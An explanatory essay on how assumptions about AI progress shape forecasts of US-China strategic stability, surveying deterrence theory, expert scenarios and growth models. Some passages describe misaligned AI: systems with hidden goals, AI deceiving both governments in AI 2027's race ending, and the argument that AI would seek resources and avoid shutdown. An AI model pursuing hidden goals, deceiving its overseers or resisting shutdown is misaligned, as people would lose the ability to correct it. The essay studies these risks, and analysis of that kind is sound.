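# How assumptions about AI progress shape forecasts of great-power stability

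## What is strategic stability, and why do forecasts of it depend on AI?

Strategic stability is a condition in which rival powers feel no pressure to strike first, or to build arms for fear of a first strike. The idea comes from American nuclear strategy of the 1950s, and for decades it concerned mainly the nuclear forces of the United States and the Soviet Union. Analysts now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI) as well, mostly with the United States and China in mind. Some expect AI to make war between great powers more likely, some expect little change, and a few think it could increase stability. Many of them share roughly the same theory of deterrence but disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether the leading country will keep its lead.

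Strategic stability has two parts. First-strike stability holds when neither side gains by attacking first in a crisis. Arms-race stability holds when neither side feels driven to build more weapons in peacetime because the other does. Two countries can have one without the other. If both have well-hidden missiles, they may be safe in a crisis and still spend heavily every year to keep those missiles hidden.

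### Striking second

Second-strike capability is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with unacceptable damage. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) argued that deterrence depends on the force that would still reach the attacker after his attack, which can be far smaller than the force his victim started with. Many commentators in the 1950s had assumed instead that neither side could sensibly attack once both had nuclear weapons.

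To deter an attack, a nuclear force must meet all six requirements on Wohlstetter's list. It must be affordable and safe to run in peacetime, and it must survive an enemy strike. Leaders must be able to decide to retaliate and get the order out. The weapons must then reach enemy territory, penetrate its defences and destroy targets that may be sheltered. On survival, Wohlstetter was answering a journalist who had written that ten obsolete bombers with hydrogen bombs would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. He put the chance of any one of those bombers surviving on the ground at about one in a million, even if the ten were dispersed and in very strong shelters. The standard example of second-strike capability is a missile submarine that the enemy cannot find.

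If neither side has such a force, the situation resembles a gun duel in a Western, where shooting first is the only good way to survive. The economist Thomas Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, studied how a small initial chance of attack might grow as each side worries that the other's fear will lead it to attack. Schelling (1980), in an essay first published in 1959, gave the test that strategists still use: the balance is stable only when neither side can use a first strike to destroy the other's ability to strike back. By this test, even two equal arsenals are dangerous if both are vulnerable.

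Schelling's arithmetic also shows that arms-race stability is a different thing from having few arms. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter its rival, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. Against 200 missiles, an attacker who fires everything at once needs slightly more than 200. Against 400 he needs more than 800, and against 800 more than 2,400. So larger arsenals on both sides can make a first strike harder, and a small lead worth less. But the result hangs on the even chance. Raise it to nine in ten, and fewer than 800 attacking missiles will do against 800. (All these numbers are illustrative.)

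### Fear, prevention and preemption

States that want only safety can still create instability. *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) describes how policies that increase one state's security tend to decrease that of others. The Cuban missile crisis is an example. In early 1962, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that the United States had examined a plan for a first strike during the previous summer's Berlin crisis (Acton 2013, *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*). Fear for his own limited long-range force helped persuade him to send missiles to Cuba, which Washington saw as a new threat close to its coast.

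A frightened state may also attack, either preemptively or preventively. A state attacks preemptively when it believes a strike against it is imminent. Israel's attack in June 1967 on Egyptian forces massing in the Sinai is the textbook case, though some scholars doubt that it fits. A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, as when Israel bombed Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1981, before Iraq had any nuclear weapons. Prevention is so prominent in writing about AI because it depends on a forecast that may reach years ahead, whereas preemption is a matter of hours or days.

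### Where the definitions differ

Strategists have never agreed on what "strategic stability" means. *Strategic Stability* (Colby and Gerson, 2013) shows that early writers, who just said "stability", meant almost only stability in a crisis. Washington and Moscow agreed on an equally narrow definition in 1990, which required only that no country have an incentive to launch a nuclear strike first (Trenin, 2019, *Strategic Stability in the Changing World*). The usual academic definition covers arms races too. Acton reports that some people use the phrase for any peaceful and harmonious security environment, which is too vague to use in forecasting.

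Even the narrow terms are used inconsistently. Pollack (2017) treats "crisis stability" and "first-strike stability" as synonyms. Acton reserves "first-strike stability" for technical features, such as the hardness of silos and the accuracy of missiles. He argues that these features are necessary for stability in a crisis but cannot guarantee it, because leaders also panic, misread signals and take bad advice. He defines stability as a situation in which neither party has, or thinks it has, a reason to change its nuclear posture out of concern that the other might use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. This definition treats crises and arms races as one phenomenon on different timescales.

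Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, defines strategic stability more broadly. Two or more countries have a stable relationship when they perceive a stable balance of power, in both capabilities and intentions, so that none of them needs to start or escalate a war unless it does so deliberately. The concept originated with nuclear weapons, but his definition also extends beyond them. It does not include arms races.

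The difference matters for AI. Suppose China sabotages American data centres because it fears permanent economic and military inferiority, and neither side is considering a nuclear strike. Under Acton's definition, that is a serious conflict but not a failure of strategic stability. Horowitz counts pressure for a preventive strike as instability, so the case probably qualifies under his definition, although his exception for deliberate war makes this debatable. Much of what people fear from AI is this kind of conflict, so a definition that covers pressure to strike first by any means, and still includes the arms race, fits the subject better than the strictly nuclear one.

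*Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, a 2026 essay, raises a more basic objection. It finds little historical evidence that accidents or surprise attacks driven mainly by military technology have been the primary causes of modern wars. Pearl Harbor, the model for the feared "bolt from the blue", followed American demands that both governments understood to make war very likely. Most historians now attribute the outbreak of war in 1914 more to deliberate political choices than to mobilisation timetables. Acton had already conceded most of this. He claims only that once relations have collapsed for some other reason, it is much better if nobody feels forced to shoot first. That seems right, and it limits what any forecast in this field can mean, because even if AI increases the pressure to strike, war would still require a dispute, such as one over Taiwan.

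### AGI, superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) each used their own definition in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, but most definitions included human-level or better performance on a general range of valuable tasks, with some autonomy. Horowitz describes AGI as AI that can follow broad instructions and design its own subsidiary algorithms for new problems. He sets it aside because his subject is algorithms built for particular tasks, so his conclusions about nuclear risk cover a narrower technology than many of the more alarming forecasts do.

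Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly all cognitive domains, presumably including weapons design and strategy. One proposed route to it is an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration in which AI improves AI and each advance speeds up the next.

An example with invented numbers shows why the last condition matters. Suppose an AI system takes twelve months to build its successor, and each generation does research twice as fast as the one before. The next steps take six months, then three, then six weeks, and the whole explosion fits inside two years, though in practice some resource would run out first. If each improvement is also twice as hard to find as the last, the extra speed only offsets the extra difficulty. Every generation then takes twelve months, and there is no explosion even though AI is doing the research.

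### One announcement, two forecasts

A precedent in Wohlstetter's essay suggests that even a careful analyst would struggle to avoid taking a view on this. In 1956 Patrick Blackett, a Nobel prize-winning physicist with wartime experience of military research, published a fairly reassuring study of the nuclear balance. Along the way he judged it unlikely that the United States had found a way to make a hydrogen bomb small enough for an intercontinental missile, but it had done so in secret. The mistake invalidated Blackett's calculations about missile attacks on bomber bases and, in Wohlstetter's view, much of his optimism.

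Any calculation about missiles has to assume some warhead, even if it doesn't state one. Likewise, a forecast of strategic stability that leaves out AI assumes that AI will not change anything that matters to deterrence, which is itself a strong claim about AI. Schelling saw the general problem in 1959. Future discoveries might protect retaliatory forces faster than they exposed them, or the reverse, and he saw no reason to presume that diplomacy could correct a bad outcome.

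In an imagined case, a US lab announces that its AI now does most of the lab's research. Two analysts, Ann and Ben, believe the announcement. They agree that China wants to survive and keep its independence, that it has nuclear weapons, and that its leaders weigh the risk of acting against the risk of waiting.

Ann expects a lasting lead. She thinks automated research will speed up its own improvement, and that China will not be able to copy the results as quickly as they arrive. She also thinks a large enough lead will turn into military power, perhaps into a decisive strategic advantage, which would let one state impose its will on all others, including nuclear powers. If so, China's position gets worse with every month of delay, because sabotage or attack, though dangerous now, may be useless later. Ann therefore forecasts strong pressure for preventive action, and an American effort to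 guard the laboratory and hurry, which would frighten China further.

Ben expects slow diffusion, meaning that the technology will come into wide use well after it is invented. He thinks automated researchers will still have to wait for chips and experiments, and that Chinese laboratories will reach similar results within a year or so by fast following, which means copying or stealing the leader's work at lower cost. Armed forces will then need years to test new systems and train people to use them. On these premises, China would lose little by waiting but could lose everything by attacking a nuclear power. Ben therefore forecasts more spending on both sides, somewhat weaker arms-race stability, and hardly any new reason to strike first.

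Ann and Ben both reason correctly, and each would have to accept the other's forecast if they accepted the other's premises. They agree about Chinese rationality and the theory of deterrence, so arguing about either would not resolve their disagreement. They would learn more by watching whether the laboratory's next models arrive at shorter intervals, and how many months a Chinese laboratory takes to match them. Their premises can also be combined, since a laboratory might pull steadily ahead while its country's armed forces make almost no use of its inventions. China would then have a reason to worry, but also several years to do something less drastic than attack.

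### Capability, use and belief

The mixed case is possible only because "progress in AI" can refer to AI's technical capabilities, how states use them, or what leaders believe about them. How states use AI depends on budgets, doctrine, training and law, and leaders' beliefs may not match either the capabilities or their use.

An army can be slow to use a capability that already exists because its commanders don't trust it. Horowitz notes that breech-loading and repeating rifles were mature technology when the American Civil War began, but leading Union generals distrusted them and preferred muzzle-loaders. He draws on that episode for a theory of misplaced trust in military AI. He also holds that leading in a technology is less than half of what it takes to gain military power. If he is right, that counts against the last step in Ann's reasoning, from a technical lead to a military one.

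States can also act on beliefs that overstate what AI can do. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not make possible a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear power. In the same volume, Karl Mueller points out that fear of such a strike could still lead a rival to take preventive action, whether or not the strike was feasible.

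Ann and Ben both assumed the announcement was true, but a laboratory might exaggerate to please investors. Even if its AI did do most of the research, it might contribute nothing to American forces for years. Beijing would have to decide how to respond before it knew whether the claim was true or when the AI would contribute to American forces. If a laboratory made the same advance and kept it secret, Beijing might not respond at all.

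## What do experts expect of AI, and where do they disagree?

Ann and Ben are invented, but real forecasters hold similar views, and some hold views that neither would accept. Most of these forecasters were advising governments on AI policy or trying to work out when AI would take over AI research, and few set out to forecast war. Their work matters for strategic stability because each of them assumes a capability trajectory, meaning how fast, how far and how evenly AI abilities will advance.

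### Mirage, normal technology or autonomous power

*Converging Risks*, a 2026 report by the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, divided the policy debate into three camps. More than 300 people attended the workshops that informed the report.

People in the "mirage" camp think today's systems are limited and will stay that way. In their view, AI looks more general than it is because companies choose their demonstrations, developers can game benchmarks (standard tests of AI), and people readily see a mind behind fluent language. They compare AI with cryptocurrency and with earlier AI booms that ended in disappointment and funding cuts. They worry that a bubble will misdirect investment and that governments will buy systems that don't work. They accept that some tools are useful.

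The "normal technology" camp compares AI with steam and electricity. Electricity greatly raised productivity, but only after factory owners reorganised their factories around it, and this camp expects decades of similar adjustment to AI. It focuses more on the firms, armies and ministries that use AI than on the models themselves. The risks it sees include people trusting AI too much, systems passing trials but failing in practice, and some states adopting AI faster than others.

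People in the "autonomous power" camp think that current systems may lead within years to AI far more capable than people, and that even well-intentioned developers may struggle to control it. They point to rapid progress, especially in software engineering, and argue on theoretical grounds that acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown would help a system achieve almost any ambitious goal. Many leaders of the companies that build the most advanced models hold views at least close to these. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, reports that these leaders believe performance will keep rising predictably with more data, more computing power and larger models. If they are right, he writes, superintelligence could arrive in three to five years.

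The Federation lists six reasons why the camps disagree, and the most useful for readers of forecasts is probably their choice of comparison. People who compare AI with cryptocurrency, electricity or an alien species start with very different expectations, before they look at any evidence. The camps also disagree about which evidence counts. Some people extrapolate from benchmark scores, while others give more weight to failures in real use. A third group thinks it is a mistake to wait for direct evidence of the most extreme risks, because the harm might come first.

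The mirage camp's claim that AI is near the limits of its capability has become hard to defend. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK's Government Office for Science, cites measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. In March 2024, leading models could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes roughly half the time. By February 2026, they could do the same with 12-hour tasks. Progress may be slower in other fields, because software is easier to check than most work, but the gains in software show little sign of a limit. The camp's separate claim about a bubble could still be right, since investors can lose fortunes on a technology that works, as many did on railways.

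Even if the mirage camp were right about capability, governments that believed the hype might still arm themselves, or attack, because of it.

### Three speeds, and more than one kind of politics

The Government Office for Science built its scenarios around the state of AI in 2030. If progress slows, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. If it continues, AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. If it takes off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all of them. Even in the slowest scenario, AI systems are substantially more capable than those of 2026, so none of the scenarios reflects the mirage view.

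Officials wrote five scenarios across the three trajectories and scored each from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties, including capability and global cooperation. A cooperation score of 1 means that rivalry drives fragmentation and conflict. Even at a score of 5, strategic competition and the militarisation of AI persist, but nations agree on shared standards for AI.

The Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios both score 3 for capability, but they score 5 and 1 respectively for cooperation. In Augmented Growth, dangerous incidents push allied countries to agree on safety standards, although compliance is hard to verify. In Transformation Economy, two American companies dominate the market, and many other countries depend on technology they do not control. The two slow scenarios, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, also share a capability score. Strong cyber defences prevent serious escalation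 in Slow Burn, whereas in Open Frontier attackers generally outpace defenders and state cyberwarfare raises tensions.

The accelerated scenario, Take-Off, is the most alarming for great-power stability. The United States leads China narrowly, and their arms race is as tense as the Cold War. Even a small lead might let one side blind its adversary through cyberwarfare, so states act more recklessly to avoid permanent disadvantage. The leading AI system has hidden goals, and people dismiss the warning signs because they are in a hurry.

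These scores are assumptions, and the Office gives no probabilities, so they cannot show that faster AI causes conflict. But officials could write a coherent story in which the same level of AI goes with either broad cooperation or very little. Conflict can also affect AI progress. In Open Frontier, progress slows after 2028 because geopolitical conflict disrupts the supply of chips. A forecaster who treats AI progress as fixed when estimating its effect on the chance of war would miss this.

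Slower progress may not be good for the United States either. In both slow scenarios, the Office thinks the slowdown could make a rival more likely to overtake the country.

### Fast capabilities, slower effects

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor introduced the phrase "normal technology" in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which counts even electricity and the internet as normal. They were objecting to treating AI as something like a separate species. Readers often took the essay as a prediction that AI would improve slowly, a misreading the pair have tried to correct.

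Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, describe a long causal chain between better AI and its effects on society. They argue that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, which gives institutions many chances to shape the result. Many limits on AI's power also lie outside the system, so AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. They therefore think their argument would hold even if AI began to improve itself.

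The newest version of this argument accepts fast progress more openly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they expect AI's effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations can change. They classify opinions by whether people take AI's potential seriously and whether they take these bottlenecks seriously. They place many AI chief executives and some of the industry's strongest critics among those who accept the potential but ignore the bottlenecks. These critics focus on slowing AI down because they too think that capability decides everything. People who take the bottlenecks seriously but not the potential treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues want more work that takes both seriously.

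They use medicine as an example. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks. They regard this delay as the start of the analysis, since the next question is whether people can make trials faster.

They also think AI research may be harder to automate than many forecasters suppose. AI has advanced rapidly on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and they see a "growing chasm" between these tasks and open-ended ones. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor rejected the idea of a sudden takeoff outright. Kapoor and colleagues now take a more cautious position and plan to measure progress towards one.

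The normal technology and autonomous power camps disagree mainly about whether a sufficiently capable AI could get around the outside limits, for instance by simulating a drug trial well enough that nobody needs to run it. The military version of this dispute is harder to judge than the medical one. Armed forces are large institutions with slow procurement and long training, which fits the normal technology view well. But a government that fears defeat may waive rules that a drug regulator would keep, and a small team can carry out a cyberattack without army-wide adoption. The bottleneck argument therefore seems strong for reorganising armies but weaker for secret capabilities that a few people can use.

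### Eight possible worlds

Jake Sullivan was the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman built AI systems in the US government. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (*Foreign Affairs*, January 2026), they complain that confident arguments about AI strategy rest on hidden assumptions, and they ask three questions to expose them.

- Will AI progress lead to superintelligence, or will it be "bounded and jagged"? Bounded progress reaches limits, at least for a while. Jagged progress is uneven, so that AI might excel at mathematics and struggle with judgement.
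- Is catching up easy or hard? Fast following is easy if a rival can steal a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or train a cheaper model to imitate it. It is hard if the best AI also depends on special chips, data and expertise.
- Is China racing to build the most advanced AI, or is it concentrating on using AI and copying American advances later?

Two answers to each question make eight worlds.

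| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | Kind of competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Something between an arms race and a space race, perhaps with a new Manhattan Project |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | The United States stands alone and must decide how to use its lead |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | All-out proliferation, with short leads and heavy spending on defence |
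| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | A brief American lead, then a contest to spread AI abroad |
| 5 | Bounded | Hard | Racing | A long, grinding race to innovate, with lower stakes |
| 6 | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | A comfortable American lead |
| 7 | Bounded | Easy | Racing | A race to get AI into use around the world |
| 8 | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | A commercial contest like the one over 5G mobile networks |

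Ann's forecast belongs in World One, and Ben's in World Seven or Eight. World One is the worst for first-strike stability. In it, Sullivan and Feldman imagine a short period when the United States has superintelligence and China does not. Washington would then have to decide whether to stop others from getting it. China could presumably foresee that decision and might act before the United States got superintelligence. The two countries might instead agree to limit development, but Sullivan and Feldman expect such a deal to be fragile because the two sides distrust each other, compliance is hard to verify, and it is tempting to cheat. They are a little more hopeful about a deal in World Three, where superintelligence is easy to copy and both powers would know that terrorists or rogue states could get it.

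The peace in World Two may not last. Sullivan and Feldman think China would probably start racing "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence. They also accept that China's choice depends partly on the other two questions, namely how fast it thinks AI is improving and how hard it would be to catch up. China's strategy could therefore change within months. The eight worlds are better read as positions that countries may move between than as separate futures.

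The grid was built for choosing American policy and gives no probabilities. It also leaves out some things that a forecast of war needs. Sullivan and Feldman say that even a narrow lead in superintelligence could prove decisive, but they do not ask how a lead would become military power. They treat loss of human control as a risk within several worlds, not as its own axis, although they suggest adding one if superintelligence comes within reach.

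### A fast forecast written out in full

The best-known forecast of fast AI progress is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a narrative that describes month by month how AI might become superintelligent by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher and Scott Alexander is a blogger. About 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people informed the scenario, and its authors said they aimed for accuracy, not advocacy.

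The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese rival, DeepCent. The chain that leads from *AI 2027*'s automated research to a confrontation has seven links:

1. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research, because automating more of the work lets it move faster than its rivals.
2. AI agents take over coding, and research accelerates sharply.
3. China is short of chips. It gathers much of its computing power at one huge site but still falls behind.
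4. China steals the weights of one of OpenBrain's best models.
5. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks, and both countries move forces around Taiwan.
6. OpenBrain's research reaches ten times its normal pace and produces a superhuman AI researcher, which turns out to have goals that its makers did not intend.
7. With China close behind, the Americans must decide whether to slow down or keep racing.

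AI 2027 has two endings. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts down the dangerous model. In the race ending, the model stays in use and eventually kills almost everyone. Neither ending includes a war between the United States and China. In the race ending, the two countries even make peace, with the help of AI systems that are deceiving both of them. This well-known forecast of an intelligence explosion therefore predicts a severe crisis between the great powers, but presents loss of control as the greater danger.

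Each link depends on a different assumption, so a reader could accept the first two and reject the rest. The theft matters only if a stolen model gives China much of what OpenBrain has. The moves around Taiwan make sense only if leaders expect AI to change the military balance and know enough about each other's progress to be frightened.

The AI 2027 team has revised its dates several times. In November 2025 it added a note clarifying that 2027 had been the team's single most likely year for AGI, but that their median estimates were somewhat later. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner, in *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, reported a new, later forecast of the early 2030s for AI that codes autonomously and 2034 for superintelligence. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of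 the pace the scenario predicted, and they later raised this estimate to about 75%.

Then the dates began to move closer again. In the spring, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The term means an AI good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

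The largest change came on November 10, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. A company with such AI would rather rely on it entirely than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their main reason was METR's estimate of how quickly Anthropic, a leading AI company, is now making progress. They calculate from it that AI has already progressed about 1.7 times as fast as it used to, which would put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4% chance.

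METR's range was wide, so the dates could move again. (The next section covers whether AI is really speeding up AI research this much.) Lifland and colleagues have also changed their minds about who would be ahead. In *AI 2027*, one company dominates the American industry. In a later scenario, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the leading company has two American rivals only one month behind it. Lifland and colleagues now think that if a US company trains a superhuman researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the method and perhaps the weights. They expect very fast progress but are rather doubtful that a lead would be secure.

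### Six separate premises

People often treat a view like this as one opinion, called "short timelines" or "believing in AGI". For forecasting war, it is better to split it into six premises. The table starts from a version of Ann's forecast in which AI improves very fast, reaches superintelligence, stays under human control and gives the United States a lasting, visible and militarily decisive lead. Each row changes one answer and leaves the other five alone. (All the cases are imagined.)

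| Premise | What it asks | What happens if only this answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | How fast does AI improve? | Superintelligence takes thirty years. China has decades to protect its forces or negotiate. |
| Ceiling | How capable does AI become? | AI stops at the level of a good human expert, but thousands of copies still learn to track China's submarines. The threat remains. |
| Durability of a lead | How long can the leader stay ahead? | China steals each new model within weeks. It has much less reason to attack. |
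| Conversion into military power | Can a lead in AI defeat a rival's forces, including its nuclear weapons? | American AI transforms science but cannot find every Chinese missile. China can still retaliate. |
| Visibility to rivals | Can others see how far the leader has got? | China learns of the lead too late to attack. There is no preventive war, but China may face an ultimatum. |
| Human control | Does the AI do what its owners intend? | The leading AI pursues its own goals. Both countries are in danger and have a reason to cooperate, if they notice. |

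Each of these cases is consistent, so the premises are logically independent, meaning that no answer follows from the other five. Proving that AI will improve quickly, for example, does not prove that a lead will last or that it will let its holder defeat a nuclear power.

An expert can therefore expect superintelligence and still forecast stability. Suppose that an American company builds superintelligence in 2028 and China has its own version six weeks later. Both countries use it to design better sensors and better ways of hiding. Each side still has some submarines that the other cannot find, and the leaders on both sides know it. Neither can disarm the other, so neither gains by striking first. Both would probably spend heavily on weapons because each would worry about the other's next discovery, so arms-race stability might still be poor. But the crisis that Ann fears would not follow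 from superintelligence alone. James Fearon's doubts about a disarming strike lead to a similar forecast, even if one country's lead lasts for years.

A forecaster can just as consistently expect modest AI and predict instability. A system that could only find submarines, and could not use language or improve itself, could still ruin a country's second-strike capability.

Experts focus mostly on three of the six premises. The Federation's camps differ mainly over pace, ceiling and human control. Sullivan and Feldman also consider how long a lead would last. Kapoor and colleagues focus on the step from capability to effects, and conversion into military power is one example of that step. Visibility is not among the Federation's six disagreements, the Government Office for Science's six uncertainties or Sullivan and Feldman's three questions. For anyone interested in war, this omission is odd,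 because a state can respond only to what it sees or suspects.

Visibility also shows that the same answer to a premise is not always the dangerous one. China can relax if it can see that a lead is small, but if it can see that a decisive lead is six months away, it knows exactly how long it has to attack. Secrecy could prevent that attack, or it could lead China to assume that a laboratory years from success is about to succeed.

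The premises are logically independent, but evidence about one can still bear on the others. Automated research might raise the pace and also help the leader pull away. A low ceiling would tend to shorten a lead, because others could catch up once the leader reached it. So a forecaster who changes their mind about pace should also reconsider how long a lead would last, though the new estimate could be longer or shorter. Lifland and colleagues, for example, now expect much faster progress than they did in the summer, but they also expect China to be able to steal the result.

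## Would a lead in AI grow, last or fade?

How much a six-month lead in AI matters depends on how much progress happens in six months. If progress slows, the lead matters less, even if the follower stays six months behind. If progress speeds up, the same six months may be the difference between a useful tool and a weapon the follower can't counter. So Ann could be right that an American lead would grow, and Ben could also be right that China would stay about six months behind.

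### What half a year is worth

A small model makes this exact. (All its numbers are illustrative.) Let A be the leader's AI capability, which starts at 1 and grows according to the law

dA/dt = A^r

The left side is the speed at which A rises, per year. The exponent r sets how strongly current capability contributes to further progress. Since A starts at 1, it initially grows at 100% a year, whatever the value of r. The follower takes the same path half a year later, so the leader's advantage at time t is A(t) / A(t − 0.5).

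If r is 1, growth is proportional to capability, as with compound interest. Capability is then A = e^t, where e is about 2.72. Dividing the leader's e^t by the follower's e^(t − 0.5) gives e^0.5, or about 1.65, so the leader stays about 65% ahead forever.

If r is 1.5, the growth rate keeps rising. The rate of change of 1/√A is −½A^(−1.5) times A^1.5, which is −½. Since 1/√A starts at 1, it equals 1 − t/2, so A = 4/(2 − t)². The leader's ratio is then ((2.5 − t)/(2 − t))², which is 2.25 after one year and 12.25 after 1.8 years. It grows without limit as t approaches two years, when capability itself would become infinite.

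If r is 0.5, √A rises by ½ each year, so A = (1 + t/2)². The ratio of the leader's A to the follower's is then ((2 + t)/(1.5 + t))², which falls from 1.44 after one year to 1.09 after ten.

The time between leader and follower matters as well as the ratio of their capabilities, because some abilities have a threshold. Suppose that tracking a rival's submarines requires a capability of 5. Under each of these growth laws, the follower reaches that level exactly half a year after the leader. The leader can therefore be the only one with a particular weapon for six months, even while the ratio is shrinking.

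The model leaves out a lot, most importantly copying and physical bottlenecks. It assumes the follower learns nothing from the leader. If the follower could copy each advance after two months, the ratio at 1.8 years in the accelerating case would be about 3.4 instead of 12.25, though it would still grow without limit as two years approached. The model also assumes the leader never has to wait for chips, electricity or experimental results, which is why capability can become infinite in it. Both sides follow the same growth law, although in reality one may have far more computing power.

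### Why progress might accelerate, and why it might not

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for a growing lead in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought that AGI was plausible by 2027 and that companies could then run hundreds of millions of copies, which might make a decade's worth of improvements in AI algorithms in a year or less. He concluded that a lead of months could be decisive in war, and that American laboratories were about to give the lead away through lax security. The essay is now dated, since researchers can measure some of what he had to guess.

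In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that a century of technological progress in under a decade is likely. Their argument rests on the total amount of thinking that goes into research. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and they estimate that the cognitive labour of AI grows more than 500 times faster. At such rates, even a small AI contribution would soon exceed the human one. As an illustration, if AI did 1% as much research as people and its labour grew tenfold a year, it would match all human researchers after two years and do ten times as much as them after three. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect less of a speed-up in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development and particle physics. The development of new submarines and missiles is presumably limited in the same way.

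None of this determines the exponent, but *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows how a model from growth economics can produce one. In that model, the speed of research is proportional to L^λ, where L is the number of researchers and λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. Ideas also get harder to find as A rises, at a rate set by β. Together, these assumptions make dA/dt proportional to L^λ × A^(1 − β). With a fixed number of human researchers, growth is slower than exponential.

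If A measures how efficiently AI uses its chips and AI does the research, a fixed stock of chips can run a number of AI researchers proportional to A. Replacing L with A gives A^(1 + λ − β), so r = 1 + λ − β. Progress then accelerates only if λ is larger than β, meaning that the extra researchers add more than the growing difficulty of finding ideas takes away. To use illustrative values again, if λ is 0.7 and β is 0.4, r is 1.3 and the lead grows. If β is 1 instead, r is 0.7 and the lead fades. Much of the argument about an intelligence explosion is about whether λ is larger than β, and nobody knows either number well.

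The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that growth of this kind would last. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025), he argues that good ideas become harder to find, that a single slow step can hold up a whole process, and that computing eventually meets physical limits. He also points out that huge increases in computing power have often produced only steady improvements in performance, for instance in chess. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, count his paper among perhaps the strongest sceptical pieces.

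The chess example is weaker than it looks because, as Ord explains, chess ratings are logarithmic. A steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a given opponent, and there is no agreed scale for intelligence that would settle which description is right. The small model above has the same problem, since a ratio that grows on one scale may stay constant on another. This objection does not affect Thorstad's points about ideas and bottlenecks.

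Ord doubts the most extreme curves. The r = 1.5 case reaches infinity because it assumes each improvement feeds back at once. In practice, each trip round the loop takes time, which Ord calls the generation time. It ranges from seconds for redesigning the software around a model, to months for pretraining (the first and longest stage of training, on a huge body of text), to decades for replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips. If the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, capability cannot become infinite in a finite time.

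A leader's advantage can grow rapidly even if its capability never reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord gives the example of a capability that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, then 30%, and so on. It stays finite at every date, but a leader six months ahead would be about 5.8 times as capable as the follower at the end of the sixth month (1.1 × 1.2 × 1.3 × 1.4 × 1.5 × 1.6) and about 54 times as capable at the end of the twelfth.

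Ord thinks growth in a plausible explosion would start at a human pace, speed up as AI took over the work, settle at a much faster exponential rate when the generation time stopped shrinking, and level off at some ceiling. If the growth rate rose from 100% to 1,000% a year, the ratio between the leader and a follower half a year behind would go from 1.65 to e^5, or nearly 150. It would then fall back towards 1 as the leader reached the ceiling and the follower caught up. Such a lead would grow, last a while and then fade. The danger would depend on how long the fast growth went on and what the leader did in that time.

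### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The best evidence comes from Anthropic. Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks there, studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central figure as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

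Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The public estimate also varies with method, from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Still, the result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

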